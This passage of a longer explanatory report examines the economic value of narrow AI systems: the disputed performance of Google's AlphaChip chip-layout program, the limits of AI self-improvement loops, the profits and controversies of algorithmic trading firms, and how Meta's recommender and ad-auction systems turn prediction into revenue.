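But drugmakers may not follow the biologists into neglected areas. The investor Bruce Booth counts more than 100 drug programmes against each of the eight most popular targets, and he expects AI to make the crowding worse, because better design tools also make familiar targets easier to pursue. A clear rise in early tests on the newly covered proteins by about 2030 would be good evidence for the optimists. Isomorphic's drugs will take longer to judge. If ten entered trials, each with the usual 8% chance of approval and independent of the others, there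 would be a 43% chance that all ten failed.

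## Has AI chip layout given its owner an advantage in computing?

DeepMind gave away AlphaFold 2's predictions and kept little of their value. Google is better placed to profit from a program that designs chips, because it designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and would keep any savings. Google says it has had such a program since 2020. Several chip-design researchers doubt that the program, now called AlphaChip, is as good as Google claims, and Google holds most of the evidence that could settle the question.

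### What AlphaChip places

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a unit that does arithmetic. Each block contains macros, which are large rectangular components, mostly memory, and standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. A block may have several hundred macros and millions of standard cells. Engineers usually fix the positions of the macros first, a step called macro placement. Commercial software then fits the standard cells around them and draws the wires.

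A good layout puts connected components close together, because long wires slow signals down and use more power. Nobody knows the exact path of a wire until late in the process, so programs estimate its length from the smallest rectangle that encloses the components it joins. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, a critique of AlphaChip by a veteran chip-design researcher, gives the usual formula:

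length = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

If a wire joins components at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5), its estimated length is 3 + 5, or 8. Minimising this alone would pack the components so tightly that the wires would not fit, so AlphaChip's score also penalises crowding:

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how crowded the components are and congestion how crowded the wires are, and a lower cost is better. (Google's default gives density a weight of 1, but its engineers suggested 0.5 to outside testers.)

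AlphaChip treats macro placement as a one-player game. A neural network places macros on a grid one at a time. Once all the macros are placed, a simpler program positions the standard cells in clusters, as if springs connected them, and scores the layout. AlphaChip gets no feedback until then. It trains first on older blocks, which is called pre-training, and then on the block it has to lay out.

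AlphaChip, like a chess program, can practise using few resources and gets an exact score. But its score, unlike the result of a chess game, is only a proxy for the fast, low-power chip that its users want. Engineers can't measure speed and power properly until the commercial software has finished the block.

### Google's claim and the first challenge

Mirhoseini and her colleagues at Google (2021) reported in *Nature* that their method produced a usable layout in under six hours, while the strongest alternative took experts months. They compared it on five TPU blocks with human engineers and an academic program called RePlAce. They also compared it with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that moves components around at random and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. In September 2024, Google DeepMind named the method AlphaChip, released a pre-trained version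 and called its layouts "superhuman" in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

Another group at Google had already reached the opposite conclusion. Its 2022 draft, *Stronger Baselines*, claimed that properly configured simulated annealing beat AlphaChip. The group ran its tests on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. On one IBM circuit, according to Markov, AlphaChip's wires were 60% longer than RePlAce's.

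Google refused to publish the draft because an internal committee decided that the draft's experiments did not support its conclusions. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, add that they gave the committee short scripts that let AlphaChip beat the draft's annealing results. They also point out that Markov had co-written the draft without saying so in his critique, and had worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Google fired another researcher who had co-written the draft and had accused the AlphaChip researchers of fraud, and he sued. *Nature* investigated the criticisms and in September 2024 published an addendum that upheld the paper. Outsiders still can't check which group was right about the TPU blocks, because Google has not released them.

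### The San Diego tests

The most thorough outside test is *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, heavily revised in late 2025), by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, where Kahng helped to develop RePlAce. Their original study found that annealing, human experts and commercial software generally did better than AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team had not run AlphaChip as described, so the team changed its procedure.

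| Google's objection to the original study | What the update did |
|---|---|
| AlphaChip had no pre-training | Started from Google's own pre-trained version |
| 26 processes gathered practice games, against 512 in *Nature* | Used 256, since Google's papers suggest that more only save time |
| 8 graphics chips did the training, against 16 | Kept 8, the number that gave the best result in a later Google paper |
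| Training stopped too early | Trained for up to 400 rounds instead of the suggested 200 |
| The test chips used old 45- and 12-nanometre technology | Added 7-nanometre designs, including the only one Google has released |

The main comparison uses three open processor designs with 133, 220 and 324 macros, each in three manufacturing technologies, for a total of nine cases. Cheng and colleagues compared AlphaChip, both trained from scratch and with Google's pre-training, against RePlAce, annealing, layouts by human experts and a commercial program from Cadence. On the smallest design they also tried a version they had pre-trained themselves. They then completed every layout with commercial software and measured the finished block.

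The table shows how often each rival beat the version of AlphaChip with Google's pre-training, based on the full results and excluding ties. Total lateness is the sum of the delays of all signals that miss the chip's deadline.

| Rival | Shorter wires | Less power | Less total lateness | Computing for one 220-macro layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 | Under 12 hours of a person's time |
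| Cadence's program | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 3 processor-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 896 processor-hours |
| RePlAce | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 0.3 processor-hours |

AlphaChip needed about 21,500 processor-hours for the same layout. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, the run would cost about $2,100, a negligible sum for a company designing a chip. Layout quality matters more, and the human experts' layouts had less total lateness in every case. That is hard to reconcile with calling AlphaChip "superhuman", at least on these designs.

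AlphaChip did better against annealing, which had more total lateness in five of the nine cases (Cheng and colleagues give six in their text). AlphaChip also had a lower cost than the human experts in all nine, despite its losses on the finished blocks. On the 220-macro design in 45-nanometre technology, the human layout had the worst cost of any method, yet its wires were 22% shorter than the pre-trained AlphaChip's and its total lateness was 78% lower.

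Cheng and colleagues also took 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design, all with fairly low costs, and compared them in pairs. The layout with the lower cost had shorter wires in about 70% of pairs, but less total lateness in only about 55%, barely better than chance. Goldie and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this test because it left out layouts with high costs, which does tend to weaken a correlation. They also argued that training on a weak stand-in for the real goal is normal in machine learning, since language models learn many skills by guessing the next word. Language models do learn this way, but their makers then test the skills directly, and the direct tests here were unfavorable to AlphaChip.

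### What the San Diego team could not reproduce

Cheng and colleagues could not repeat the original TPU experiments without Google's blocks. Google's public code also includes two components only as compiled programs, so outsiders cannot read their source.

Training was also unreliable. Of two runs on the same machine with the same settings, one could learn normally while the other never improved. Without pre-training, AlphaChip failed on the largest 7-nanometre design and on a version of Google's own test chip enlarged to 532 macros. Google's pre-trained version handled both, but annealing still did better on the enlarged chip. According to *Nature*'s addendum, however, Google has used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros.

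Google had reported that pre-training cut the time to a good layout from 48 hours to 6. Cheng and colleagues found that on the smallest design, AlphaChip took about as long with pre-training as without it. When they pre-trained their own model on variants of a larger design, training succeeded with three or four variants but failed with five or more. As of November 2025, they knew of no one outside Google who had published a reproduction of the *Nature* results.

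The San Diego researchers seem to have run the program correctly, because they scored better on Google's public chip than Google's published run did. But they deliberately tested the method from the *Nature* paper. Google now recommends newer software for positioning the standard cells, and its chip designers may have made other improvements that outsiders haven't seen. The San Diego results are therefore strong evidence against the published method but weaker evidence about what Google uses today.

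### Has anyone shown that AlphaChip is superhuman?

No one has shown, in a way that outsiders can check, that AI chip layout has given its owner an advantage in computing. Google's best evidence for its layout system, AlphaChip, is a blind test on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020, which Goldie and colleagues describe. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the finished layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip came first most often, followed by human experts and then commercial software. It beat one commercial program 13–4 with three ties and another 15–1 with four ties. The test was well designed, but AlphaChip's developers ran it, and Google says its software licences forbid publishing a comparison that names the commercial products. Those products have also had more than six years to improve since the test.

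The other evidence is that Google uses the layouts. Its engineers put 10 AlphaChip blocks in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation, and seven in its Axion processors. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports Google's claim that the wires were 3.2% shorter than human experts' in the v5e and 6.2% shorter in Trillium. Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its research paper. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because the TPU is a multibillion-dollar project, and they say the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip even after its layouts measured better. The team's use of more of the layouts in each generation would be odd if they made the chips worse. But it shows only that the layouts were good enough for those blocks, and the best current software might still produce better ones.

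Google could settle much of this by running the current version of AlphaChip on public designs. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports that the magazine asked Google for such results and did not get them. An auditor with access to the TPU blocks could also compare AlphaChip with current commercial software, as could MediaTek, a chip designer that says it has built on the method.

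Independent researchers who favour using reinforcement learning for chip layout still consider the problem unsolved. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) at Nanjing University and Huawei report that such programs often produce worse layouts than experts do because they are trained mainly to keep wires short. The researchers instead trained their program to imitate finished layouts made with the help of human experts.

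Published results in this field also conflict. Rana, Bacchav and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarker* that one paper found a later AI program for placing macros 27% better than RePlAce and another found it 54% worse. The program's layouts are not public, so nobody can tell which paper is right. Some of the advantages claimed by both sides of the AlphaChip dispute could be just as unreliable.

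### How much could better layout be worth to Google?

Google's first TPUs entered its data centres in 2015, five years before AlphaChip laid out any part of a TPU. Their main advantage comes from an architecture specialised for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Google has also spent years writing software to run AI models on them, and it can afford to buy them in enormous numbers. Another company, TSMC, manufactures both TPUs and Nvidia's chips. AlphaChip does not contribute to the architecture, software, purchasing or manufacturing.

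The San Diego results suggest roughly how much power shorter wires save. In the six cases with larger designs, Cadence's layouts had 9 to 34% less wire than those of the pre-trained AlphaChip, and the finished blocks used about 2 to 8% less power. On the smallest design, shorter wires barely changed the power. If TPU blocks behaved the same way, 6.2% shorter wires would cut a block's power by anywhere from 0 to 3.5%. The saving for the whole chip would be smaller, because AlphaChip does not lay out all of it. A saving of 1 or 2% is worth having at the scale of Google's data centres, but a rival could make up the difference by buying slightly more electricity.

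Google might also save engineers' time. It says that AlphaChip takes hours where people take weeks or months, but it doesn't seem to have published how much time its engineers have saved. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the cost of designing a 3-nanometre chip at $600–650 million, 50–70% of it labour. If macro placement were a tenth of that labour and software eliminated it, the saving would be $30–45 million per chip. Sequoia has invested in a company that wants to cut these costs, so it has reason to stress how high they are. Finishing a chip a month or two earlier might be worth more than the wages saved, but only if the rest of the project was waiting for the layout.

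Google would also find it difficult to keep a lead, because it has published its method and a pre-trained version, and any chipmaker can license commercial layout software. General AI models are now competitors too. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, a general model that can read images. The agents look at a floor plan, propose positions for the macros, run the design software and use the results to revise the layout. They had the best timing on 14 of 16 tasks against four other programs. This was an easier test than San Diego's, because AlphaChip was not among the four and one of them, a version of annealing, failed badly on most tasks. But the agents worked towards measurements of the finished block, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip's weakness was working towards a stand-in for them.

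### Would AI that designs AI chips improve itself?

Some people think the real prize is a loop, in which AI designs better chips, the chips train better AI, and that AI designs still better chips. How much the loop adds depends on how much of each gain returns as a further gain. Suppose the first improvement makes chips 3% more efficient, and each later improvement is r times as large as the one before. The total is

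3% × (1 + r + r² + …) = 3% / (1 − r)

when r is below 1. If r is 0.1, the loop turns 3% into 3.3%, and if r is 0.5, into 6%. Only when r is 1 or more does the gain grow without limit.

Nobody has measured r for chip layout, but it is probably small. AlphaChip can already lay out a block in hours or days, so it doesn't depend on better chips. In the San Diego tests, Cadence's program usually produced better layouts with a tiny fraction of the computing power, so a lack of computing power was not what held AlphaChip back. Every block also has a best possible layout, which limits how much a program can improve. Each round of the loop takes as long as producing a new chip, which Sequoia puts at 18 to 36 months for the most advanced ones.

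AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a better example of AI speeding up its own development. It uses Gemini, Google's general language model, to propose changes to a computer program, then tests each version and builds on the best ones. Using Gemini means it isn't narrow in the way AlphaChip is, but it still needs tasks whose results a computer can score. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It also simplified a circuit for a future TPU and sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut training time by 1%.

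The last two figures imply that the calculation took only about 5% of the training time, so speeding it up further would save little, as with protein structures in drug development. Savings of this size hardly compound: ten successive improvements of 1% make training 10.5% faster, compared with 10% if they simply added up. They are still worth a lot of money at Google's scale, although the figures are DeepMind's own. To change who leads in AI, a loop would need much larger improvements, or far more of them, across most of the work of building a model.

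Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip work, have left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence to pursue the loop. In Pulse 2.0's *Ricursive Intelligence*, Goldie says the company ultimately wants "to use AI to design its own silicon substrate". Peddie, in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, reports that it had raised $335 million by January 2026, with fewer than ten employees. The latest round valued it at $4 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026). Goldie was then still describing the infrastructure as something the money would let the company build, so the valuation, like Isomorphic's, reflected investors' expectations.

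That valuation is the largest sum anyone can trace to AlphaChip, and it belongs to the program's inventors and their backers, not to Google. The backers include the venture capital arm of Nvidia, Google's biggest rival in AI chips.

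## How much money has machine trading made, and what has the money bought?

Much of the money around AlphaFold and AlphaChip comes from investors betting on future earnings. Trading firms collect their gains in cash, often on the same day, and some are enormous. But the firms say little about their software, so it's easier to find out how much they earned than how much of that came from machine skill.

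### Speed, and being right 51% of the time

In the 1990s, people still handled most trades. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, says that by the late 2000s fast trading programs had taken over most market making. A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. It has to change its offers whenever news arrives. A program can do this for thousands of shares within millionths of a second, which no group of people could do. Machine trading also narrowed spreads in its early years, so investors shared the gain through cheaper trades.

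Machines can also make a huge number of predictions that are each only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Robert Mercer, former co-chief executive of the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies, said "We're right 50.75 percent of the time" and that "you can make billions that way", according to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the firm.

Suppose a program wins $1 on 51% of its trades and loses $1 on the rest, so it earns 2 cents a trade on average. Over N independent trades, its expected profit is 0.02 × N dollars, while the typical swing due to luck (the standard deviation) grows more slowly, at about √N dollars.

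| Trades | Expected profit | Typical swing | Chance of a profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2 | $10 | 54% |
| 1,000 | $20 | $32 | 73% |
| 10,000 | $200 | $100 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | Practically 100% |

A program can reach the third row in a morning, while a person with the same skill who made four trades a day would need about ten years.

These odds depend on low costs and nearly independent trades. If each trade costs 1.5 cents, the chance of a profit after 10,000 trades falls from 98% to 69%, and if it costs more than 2 cents, every extra trade adds to the expected loss. If every pair of trades has a correlation of ρ, the swing over N trades is √(N + N(N − 1)ρ). Even a ρ of 0.001 raises the swing over a million trades from $1,000 to about $31,600, and the chance of a profit drops to 74%. Much of a trading firm's work is therefore cutting costs and hedging, which means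 taking offsetting positions so that one event can't make all its trades lose money together.

### Medallion, the fund that stopped growing

Renaissance's Medallion fund has the best long record that anyone has published. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that it averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year on that measure. Voronoi's *Jim Simons' Medallion Fund vs. S&P 500 Returns* (2024) gives an average of 39.2% after fees. Both sources take their figures from Zuckerman's book. LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* summarises a comparison by the finance professor Bradford Cornell, in which an imaginary investor with perfect market timing would have earned a compound return of 39.8% a year, compared with Medallion's 63.3% before fees.

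Medallion's fees were also unusually high. Fortune (2017) puts them at 5% of assets and 44% of profits, at a time when many hedge funds were cutting charges of 1–2% and 20%. But the people who paid these fees were mostly the people who received them. Bloomberg's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box* reports about $55 billion of profit over 28 years in a fund open only to Renaissance's roughly 300 employees and a few others with close ties to the firm.

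Medallion has also kept its lead for longer than any other system described so far. Stockfish's code is public and rivals soon rebuilt AlphaFold 3, but Renaissance publishes nothing and has probably lost few secrets. This secrecy makes it hard to tell how much of its success comes from machine learning. According to Monchau, writing on the blog of the Swiss banking group Syz, Renaissance hired Mercer and Peter Brown in 1993 from IBM, where they had worked on speech recognition, and its best years began with their new trading system.

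One hundred dollars left in Medallion from 1988 to 2018 would have grown to $398.7 million before fees, according to *Renaissance*, a post on the investment blog The 7 Circles. At that rate $20 million would have become about $80 trillion, more than all the world's listed shares were worth at the end of 2018. No investor could have compounded money this way, because Renaissance pays out profits each year to keep the fund from growing. Monchau puts the cap on the fund's size at $15 billion, while other reports have put it nearer $10 billion. At $15 billion, a 66% return is about $10 billion before fees, and the fund starts the next year at $15 billion again.

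Returns shrink as a fund grows because its own orders move prices. Suppose a program predicts that a share will rise 0.1%, and each $1 million it buys adds 0.01% to the average price it pays. Buying $1 million earns $900 and buying $5 million earns $2,500, but buying $10 million earns nothing. Fast traders face a similar limit. *A limit order book model for latency arbitrage* (Cohen and Szpruch, 2011) shows that a trader who can always get in ahead of a slower one makes risk-free profits but can't scale them up. Renaissance's larger funds, which outsiders can join, have earned lower returns than Medallion. *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (Morningstar, 2020) reports that in 2016, a slow year for Medallion, they gained 21.5% and 10.7% after fees, while Medallion gained 25%.

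### Jane Street's record year

Jane Street, a New York market maker with 3,500 employees, made $39.6 billion in net trading revenue in 2025, a Wall Street record. Sen (2026) reported that figure for Reuters, along with those for its American rivals. Optiver published its own result, and *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025* (Chmiel, 2026) takes XTX's revenue from company filings.

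| Firm | Trading revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion |
| JPMorgan Chase (a bank) | $35.8 billion |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion |
| Optiver | €4.6 billion |
| XTX Markets | £3.9 billion |

Hedgeweek (2026) cites an estimate that all trading firms outside the banks earned $114 billion that year, 45% more than in 2024. Jane Street paid a good deal of its share to its staff. Bloomberg's *Jane Street's Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026) puts their average pay at $2.68 million.

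Not all of this money came from good software. Jane Street's 2025 figure includes gains on its stakes in private companies, among them the AI company Anthropic. Sen also points to the firm's capital structure, which lets it take larger positions and hold them through bad periods. A rival with equally good programs but less money couldn't do that.

Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month* (2026). Part of the loss came from its investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI companies, and part from bets on Asian shares. IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* (2026) adds that the Asian positions declined gradually and the firm's usual hedges failed to protect it. These were large positions exposed to the same events, rather than many independent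 trades. A Jane Street partner told staff that short-term trading, meanwhile, seemed "more profitable than ever". Even after the loss, the firm had made more in the first seven months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### What is it worth to be first?

Suppose a market maker in London is offering a share at £10.00 when a price jump in Chicago makes it worth £10.02. Every fast firm sees the jump at almost the same moment. The market maker tries to cancel its offer while the others try to buy, and the exchange handles messages one at a time. If another firm's message arrives first, that firm buys the share for 2p less than it is worth. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

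Ordinary market data show only the winners of such races. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022) used a record of every message to and from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts, over 43 days in 2015. Traders raced for a typical large company's shares 537 times a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second and gained about £2 on average. Six firms won 82% of the races.

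The races accounted for about a fifth of all trading, so the small prizes added up to £42 for every £1 million that changed hands. Aquilina and colleagues applied that rate to share trading worldwide in 2018 and got $4.8 billion a year. Their estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending mainly on how close together two orders must arrive to count as a race. They warn that the extrapolation ignores differences between countries' markets. It also leaves out bonds, currencies and futures, so the total for all markets is probably higher.

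Even so, the $5 billion prize is small beside the $114 billion that trading firms earned in 2025. Predicting prices and having capital to risk probably matter more to their income than being first. The racers also have to pay for microwave links, special hardware and space beside the exchange, so the prize isn't all profit. If every firm halves its reaction time, they all pay for the upgrade and none gains on the others. A speed advantage is therefore hard to keep, although the same few firms can afford to stay in the race.

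The races also raise investors' costs, because market makers charge wider spreads to cover what they lose on outdated offers. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. An exchange could end them by collecting orders over a fraction of a second and processing them together, so that traders compete on price instead of speed.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

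A trading program sends its orders straight to the market, including the mistaken ones. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then a large American market maker, switched on new code in the program that sent out its customers' orders. Knight had installed the code incorrectly, which set off an old, defective function it had never removed. The program no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

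Knight Capital's trading system sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight ended up with several billion dollars of shares it didn't want and lost more than $460 million. According to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, the system had sent 97 emails identifying the error before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Investors saved Knight from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a rival, Getco, according to Finextra.

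Knight lacked a limit that stopped its program when the trading no longer made sense. The program wasn't intelligent, and better predictions would not have helped.

### How regulators have responded

The SEC had required such limits since 2010 under its Market Access Rule, which makes brokers control the risks of sending orders directly to an exchange. Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. The $12 million fine was under 3% of what the mistake had already cost. Since 2018, the European Union has required trading firms to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

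Since 2025, China's stock exchanges have classified an account as high-frequency if it sends at least 300 orders and cancellations in a second or 20,000 in a day, and they can charge such accounts higher fees.

In July 2025 India's market regulator, SEBI, accused Jane Street of manipulating a share index. It alleged that the firm bought large amounts of bank shares in the morning, which pushed the index up, while holding much bigger option positions that would pay off when the index fell. The firm then allegedly sold the shares. SEBI barred the firm from the market and impounded about $570 million. Jane Street denied manipulation and called the trades ordinary arbitrage. It deposited the money, SEBI lifted the ban, and the firm appealed.

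If SEBI is right, some of Jane Street's Indian profits came from moving prices rather than predicting them. That would be real-world power, but it would depend more on the size of the firm's orders than on the quality of its forecasts. SEBI could also shut one of the world's richest trading firms out of a huge market overnight.

### Robert Mercer's politics

Mercer gave $22.5 million in disclosed donations to Republican candidates and political committees in 2016, according to Jane Mayer of *The New Yorker*. He first backed Ted Cruz for president and then Donald Trump. He had also reportedly put about $10 million into the news site Breitbart, and he financed Cambridge Analytica, a company that claimed it could target voters by personality. In August 2016 Trump put two people in charge of his campaign: Steve Bannon, who ran Breitbart, and Kellyanne Conway, who had led a pro-Cruz committee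 that Mercer funded.

This is the clearest case of trading profits turning into political influence. The sum was only about 0.35% of the roughly $6.5 billion that candidates, parties and outside groups spent on that year's federal elections. It probably had an outsized effect because Mercer paid for organisations and people as well as advertisements, and did so before most wealthy Republicans had accepted Trump. Nobody can say whether Trump would have won without him.

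James Simons, who founded Renaissance, was one of the largest donors to the Democrats, so profits from the same trading programs helped fund both sides of the election. Simons also gave billions to mathematics and science, including $500 million to Stony Brook University in 2023, and may have had a more lasting influence on those fields than on politics.

The money bought only limited influence. Mercer resigned as Renaissance's co-chief executive in 2017, after months of criticism of his politics. In 2021 he, Simons and other Renaissance investors agreed to pay as much as $7 billion to settle a dispute with the US tax authorities, which donations to both parties evidently hadn't ended. Mercer's influence also depended on US court rulings from 2010 that allow unlimited donations to independent political committees. The same fortune would have bought less influence in a country with strict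 limits on donations.

### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund firm that uses machine learning to trade shares. At its peak in 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion. It spent about 1 billion yuan on a computing cluster and acquired roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their export to China in October 2022. In 2023 Liang used High-Flyer's money, chips and some of its staff to found DeepSeek, which builds general AI models.

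In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at mathematics and programming, and let anyone download it. A week later, Nvidia lost about $590 billion of its market value in a day, which was then the largest one-day loss for any company and more than any trade by High-Flyer could have caused.

Liang used High-Flyer's money to buy the means to build a broader technology, whereas Mercer used his to buy influence over people. Liang's engineers also already knew how to run thousands of chips together, which is experience that money alone doesn't provide. Trading wealth is clearly not enough to produce a leading general model. Jane Street takes in the price of High-Flyer's cluster about every day and a half and has invested in Anthropic, but it hasn't built such a model of its own.

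Trading profits aren't necessary for building strong general models either, since other Chinese companies, such as Moonshot AI and Zhipu, built theirs with money from outside investors. But High-Flyer's money meant that Liang had little need to promise anyone a quick profit, and he has said that venture capitalists were reluctant to fund pure research. High-Flyer's timing may have mattered as much as its wealth, because a year after it built its cluster, no Chinese company could legally buy the same chips from Nvidia.

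## Why did recommender and advertising systems become a source of power?

Software that chooses advertisements makes money much as a trading program does, from an enormous number of predictions that are each only slightly better than a guess, but it makes far more. Meta (2026), the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported revenue of $201 billion for 2025, about five times Jane Street's trading revenue in its record year. Advertising brought in $196.2 billion of that, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication. More than 3.5 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps every day, and its software selects much of what they see there, which could give the company influence as well as money.

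### How a feed chooses what to show

When someone opens Instagram, software called a recommender system has a fraction of a second to choose which of millions of posts to show them. The most accurate models are too slow to assess every candidate, as PracHub's *Meta Ads Ranking, Auction, And Relevance* explains for ads, so a simpler program first picks a shortlist. Meta's program for shortlisting ads is called Andromeda. A larger model then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to or hide each item on the shortlist or, if it is an ad, to buy something.

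For ordinary posts, the system combines these probabilities into one score. Twitter, now called X, published its weights in 2023. A like counted 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report of abuse −369. Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. That post scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.002, or about 0.08. A second post with a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.29, so it appears higher in the feed although the reader is less likely to like it. A 0.1% chance that the reader would report the second post would bring its score below zero.

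The software estimates the probabilities, but people at the company choose the weights. Better predictions can't determine whether a reply should count as much as 27 likes.

The system learns from each response, but purchases are harder to observe than likes or clicks because they usually happen on a shop's own website. Many shops therefore install a "pixel", a piece of code that reports each purchase to Meta, so Meta knows which people bought after seeing the ad.

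In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the company as "three giant transformers that run Facebook, Instagram, and ads recommendations". A transformer is the type of neural network that language models also use. These systems are also becoming less narrow. Meta said in its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that a language model now reads every public post in Instagram's feed and labels its topic and tone for the recommender.

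A recommender's choices take effect directly, as a trading program's do. But trading programs have to compete on exchanges that someone else owns, while Meta owns the platforms where its software runs and decides who else can show anything on them.

### An auction with three advertisers

An ad has to win an auction before anyone sees it. Power Digital, a marketing agency, gives the formula that decides the winner:

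total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants, such as a purchase, and the estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the person shown the ad will take that action. According to the advertising software company Marin Software, the quality term partly reflects how often people hide the ad. PracHub says the winner may then pay just enough to beat the runner-up's total.

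Suppose a site has 1,000 readers who hike and 1,000 who love cooking, and can show each reader one ad. Three advertisers each bid what a purchase is worth to them, and every ad has a quality term of $4 per thousand showings.

| Advertiser | Bid per purchase | Purchases per 1,000 hikers | Purchases per 1,000 cooks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots | $50 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Tents | $100 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
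| Pans | $40 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

A crude model that can't tell hikers from cooks has to use the same averages for every reader. The boot seller's total per thousand showings is 50 × 1.0 + 4, or $54, compared with $44 for the tent seller and $40 for the pan seller. The boot seller wins every reader and pays $40 per thousand showings, because $40 plus its $4 quality term equals the runner-up's $44. The site earns $80 from two thousand showings.

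A better model distinguishes hikers from cooks. Among hikers, boots now total $94 and tents $84, so the boot seller pays $80. Among cooks, pans total $68 and boots only $14, so the pan seller pays $10. The site earns $90, 12.5% more than before, and its readers make 3.4 purchases instead of 2.

Most of the extra value goes to the pan seller, who has almost no competition for cooks. If a knife maker also bids, with ads worth $60 per thousand cooks and $6 per thousand hikers, nothing changes under the crude model, because the knife maker's average value is too low to win or set the price. Under the better model, the pan seller has to pay $60, and the site earns $140, 75% more than under the crude model. A better prediction is therefore worth much more to a company whose advertisers compete for each kind of reader.

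The quality term can change which ad wins. If hikers kept hiding the boot ad and its quality fell to −$10, its total for hikers would drop to $80 and the tent seller would win with $84.

### What better prediction is worth to Meta

On its earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, Meta credited its newer models with 8.3% more ad clicks on Facebook and 15.7% more conversions, meaning purchases or other results that advertisers want. Six months earlier, in its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta had reported smaller gains, including 3.5% more clicks on Facebook and a 3% higher conversion rate on Instagram. One per cent of Meta's yearly ad revenue is about $2 billion, so even the smaller gains could be worth billions if advertisers raised their spending to match. Prediction also helps Meta choose when to show an ad. In the second half of 2025, Meta gained nearly four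 times as much extra revenue from moving Facebook's ads to the people and moments where they worked best as it did from adding more ads.

Meta's revenue grew another 29% in the first nine months of 2026, to $181.7 billion, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Little of this growth came from new users. For the third quarter, Meta (2026) reported 3% more daily users than a year before, 10% more ads and a 14% higher average price per ad. Each user therefore saw about 7% more ads. Together, the increases in ads and price amount to growth of about 25%, almost all of that quarter's 26% growth in revenue.

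Better predictions explain part of the higher price, but when Meta reported a similar rise in the previous quarter, it also credited a stronger economy and exchange rates. The figures for clicks and conversions come from Meta's own unpublished tests, and "conversions" can include purchases that would have happened without the ad. Meta says a newer feature that aims only for purchases the ad caused produces 24% more of them than its standard method. If so, the standard method spends a good part of advertisers' money on people who would have bought anyway.

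### A test with 70,000 advertisers

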